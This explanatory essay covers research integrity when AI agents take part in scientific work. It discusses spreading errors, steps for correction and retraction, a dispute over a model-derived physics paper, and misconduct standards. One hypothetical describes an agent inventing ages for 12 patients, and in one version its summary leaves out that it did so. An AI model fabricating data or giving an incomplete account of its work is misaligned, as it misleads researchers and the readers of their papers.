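In September 2006 two researchers in Zurich, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, published the structure of a related protein, which looked very different. Chang's group rechecked its data and found the swapped pairs. The group had processed several proteins with the same program, so it retracted five papers, three of them in *Science*. In the retraction letter, the group explained the sign change and expressed regret for the unproductive research others had done as a result. *Science* reported at the time that some researchers with contradictory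 evidence had struggled to publish it.

The error lasted about five years, and another group's measurement exposed it. The same could easily happen in research groups that use agents. If an agent copies a helpful-looking function from one project to the next, or several students share one file of standing instructions, a single mistake can spread to papers with different authors.

### What to do after finding an error

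When the hospital's analyst writes that 120 patients are missing, the student could have an agent repair the join in a minute. That would be a bad first move, since the agent might overwrite the table that shows what went wrong. A safer order is:

1. **Preserve the record.** The statistician makes a read-only copy of the scripts, both original tables, the joined table, the output, the transcripts and the analyst's message. She does this before anyone reruns anything.
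2. **Warn anyone who is acting on the result.** The supervisor tells the hospital the same day that the 16 percent may be too low. For every 1,000 patients it discharges, the hospital is planning for 160 returns when it should plan for 200. It shouldn't have to wait for the journal.
3. **Find every affected result.** The statistician repairs the join, reruns everything that used the table and lists each old number beside the new one. The student searches for the same code elsewhere, including in her thesis and in other projects of the group. An agent can help with the search, but a person has to confirm what it finds.
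4. **Tell the co-authors and the journal.** The supervisor, as guarantor, sends them the list with an explanation and says which conclusions no longer hold.
5. **Correct or retract.** The authors propose one or the other, and the editor decides. The supervisor then tells people known to have used the paper.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* tells authors who find an error before publication to notify the programme chairs promptly, then correct the paper if they can or withdraw it. On arXiv they can post a corrected version, but the faulty one stays permanently available, so the new version should explain what changed.

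Whether to correct or retract a paper depends on how much of it still holds. *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, Science Editor's summary of COPE's 2025 guidance, recommends a correction for a small error that leaves the conclusions intact and involves no misconduct, and a retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. The join dropped 120 patients and changed the paper's main result by a fifth, so the supervisor should expect a retraction. A correction would have been enough if the join had dropped two patients and moved the rate from 20 to 19.9 percent.

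ICMJE's recommendations also allow a journal to retract a paper and republish a corrected version, with an explanation, if the error was honest and the underlying science still appears valid. The new version must pass review again. This seems the best outcome for the hospital study, whose question and data are sound.

The authors also have to explain the cause, at least briefly. According to ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, a retraction notice should give the reason, and the retracted paper should stay public with a clear label. An explanation such as "the program excluded 120 patients whose identification numbers did not match" would let readers check their own joins. Writing "because of an AI error" would not help them do that, and it would wrongly suggest that the authors had no part in the error.

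Under the COPE guidance Ridgway cites, editors judge whether the paper is reliable, and the authors' institution judges whether anyone is at fault. An editor confident that the paper is unreliable shouldn't wait for the institution to finish. Dividing the work this way suits agent errors, since it may take a minute to show that 880 is the wrong number of patients but months to decide whether the student was careless.

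Library Learning Space (2025) reports that COPE's guidelines list undisclosed AI use among the forms of misrepresentation for which journals should retract a paper. Read literally, the guidelines would allow a journal to retract a paper with correct numbers because its authors didn't mention the agent. That would be harsh on authors who had followed a rule like NeurIPS's, though disclosing the agent takes only one paragraph.

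### When the author disputes the error

Authors and their critics sometimes disagree about whether there is an error. In late 2025 Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, announced that *Physics Letters B* had published a paper of his whose main idea came from GPT-5. The paper is about whether certain nonlinear modifications of quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argued publicly that its central mathematical condition tests for something else, so the paper doesn't settle the question. Hsu defended the paper.

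The dispute is about validation, so rerunning a program wouldn't resolve it, and the journal's reviewers had already approved the paper. The usual remedy is a published comment with a reply from the author, which lets other specialists judge. An editor who retracted the paper because one expert objected, or because a model supplied the idea, would be acting too hastily.

Accountability did work in one respect, since Oppenheim had a named person to criticise and that person replied. Specialists still have to decide whether the reply is correct, and it doesn't help that a model can write a fluent defence of either side.

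### Honest error, negligence and misconduct

In the United States, the regulation 42 CFR Part 93 covers research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. Universities have had to apply its 2024 revision since January 2026. It defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Honest error and differences of opinion don't count, so a dispute like Hsu and Oppenheim's is not a misconduct case.

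To find misconduct, an institution has to show three things by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not:

- somebody fabricated, falsified or plagiarised;
- this departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community;
- the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

The revised rule defines acting recklessly as proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Negligence, or failing to take the care that others could fairly expect, does not meet that definition and isn't misconduct under this rule. A negligent author may still lose a paper and a good deal of trust.

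Suppose the clinics' register is missing the ages of 12 of the hospital's 1,000 patients, and the agent makes up realistic ones. Three authors each publish results that include these made-up ages.

The first author checked carefully. She counted the rows, read the join and compared 50 randomly chosen ages with the register. All 50 matched, but a random sample of that size has about a 54 percent chance of including none of the 12 false ages. The agent's summary didn't mention the missing ages. This is an honest error, but she still has to correct the paper because the ages are false.

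The second author asked the agent whether the data were complete, and when it said yes, she didn't open any files to check. Whether that was reckless depends mainly on what counts as a known risk. Anyone who has read ICMJE's guidance or a vendor's terms knows that AI output can be wrong, and Resnik and colleagues would call it reckless not to review that output. One could argue in her defense that she knew the tools could make mistakes in general but had no sign of invented data in this project.

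She could also argue that she did what most of her colleagues do. Few of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues studied mentioned automated tests or review by someone else. If so few people check, failing to check may not be a significant departure from accepted practice. That argument should weaken as conferences like ICLR write a duty to verify into their rules. For now, she is clearly negligent, but it is uncertain whether she would be found reckless.

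The agent warned the third author in its final message that it had generated ages for 12 patients as placeholders and that she should replace them before publication. If she read and understood this and submitted anyway, she knowingly reported made-up data. If she saw that something was wrong with the ages and didn't look into it, she was indifferent to a risk she knew about, which fits the definition of recklessness. If she never read the message, her case is closer to the second author's. The transcript shows that the agent displayed the warning, but it may not show whether she read it. A reply such as "fine, leave them for now" would show that she had.

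European standards would treat some of these authors differently. The *European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity*, which the academies' federation ALLEA revised in 2023, also defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but it separately lists other unacceptable practices, including hiding the use of AI in creating content or drafting publications. An author who concealed the agent's use would therefore break the European code even if every number were right, whereas concealment alone isn't research misconduct under the American rule. In Germany, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's procedures cover gross negligence as well as intent, which would make the second author's position worse.

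Under the European code, authors should also get credit for correcting their papers promptly. That matters to the first author, who might otherwise fear that a retraction will look like an admission of guilt. The American rule requires an author who pleads honest error to produce evidence for it. She can show the list of 50 ages she compared with the register, if she saved it.
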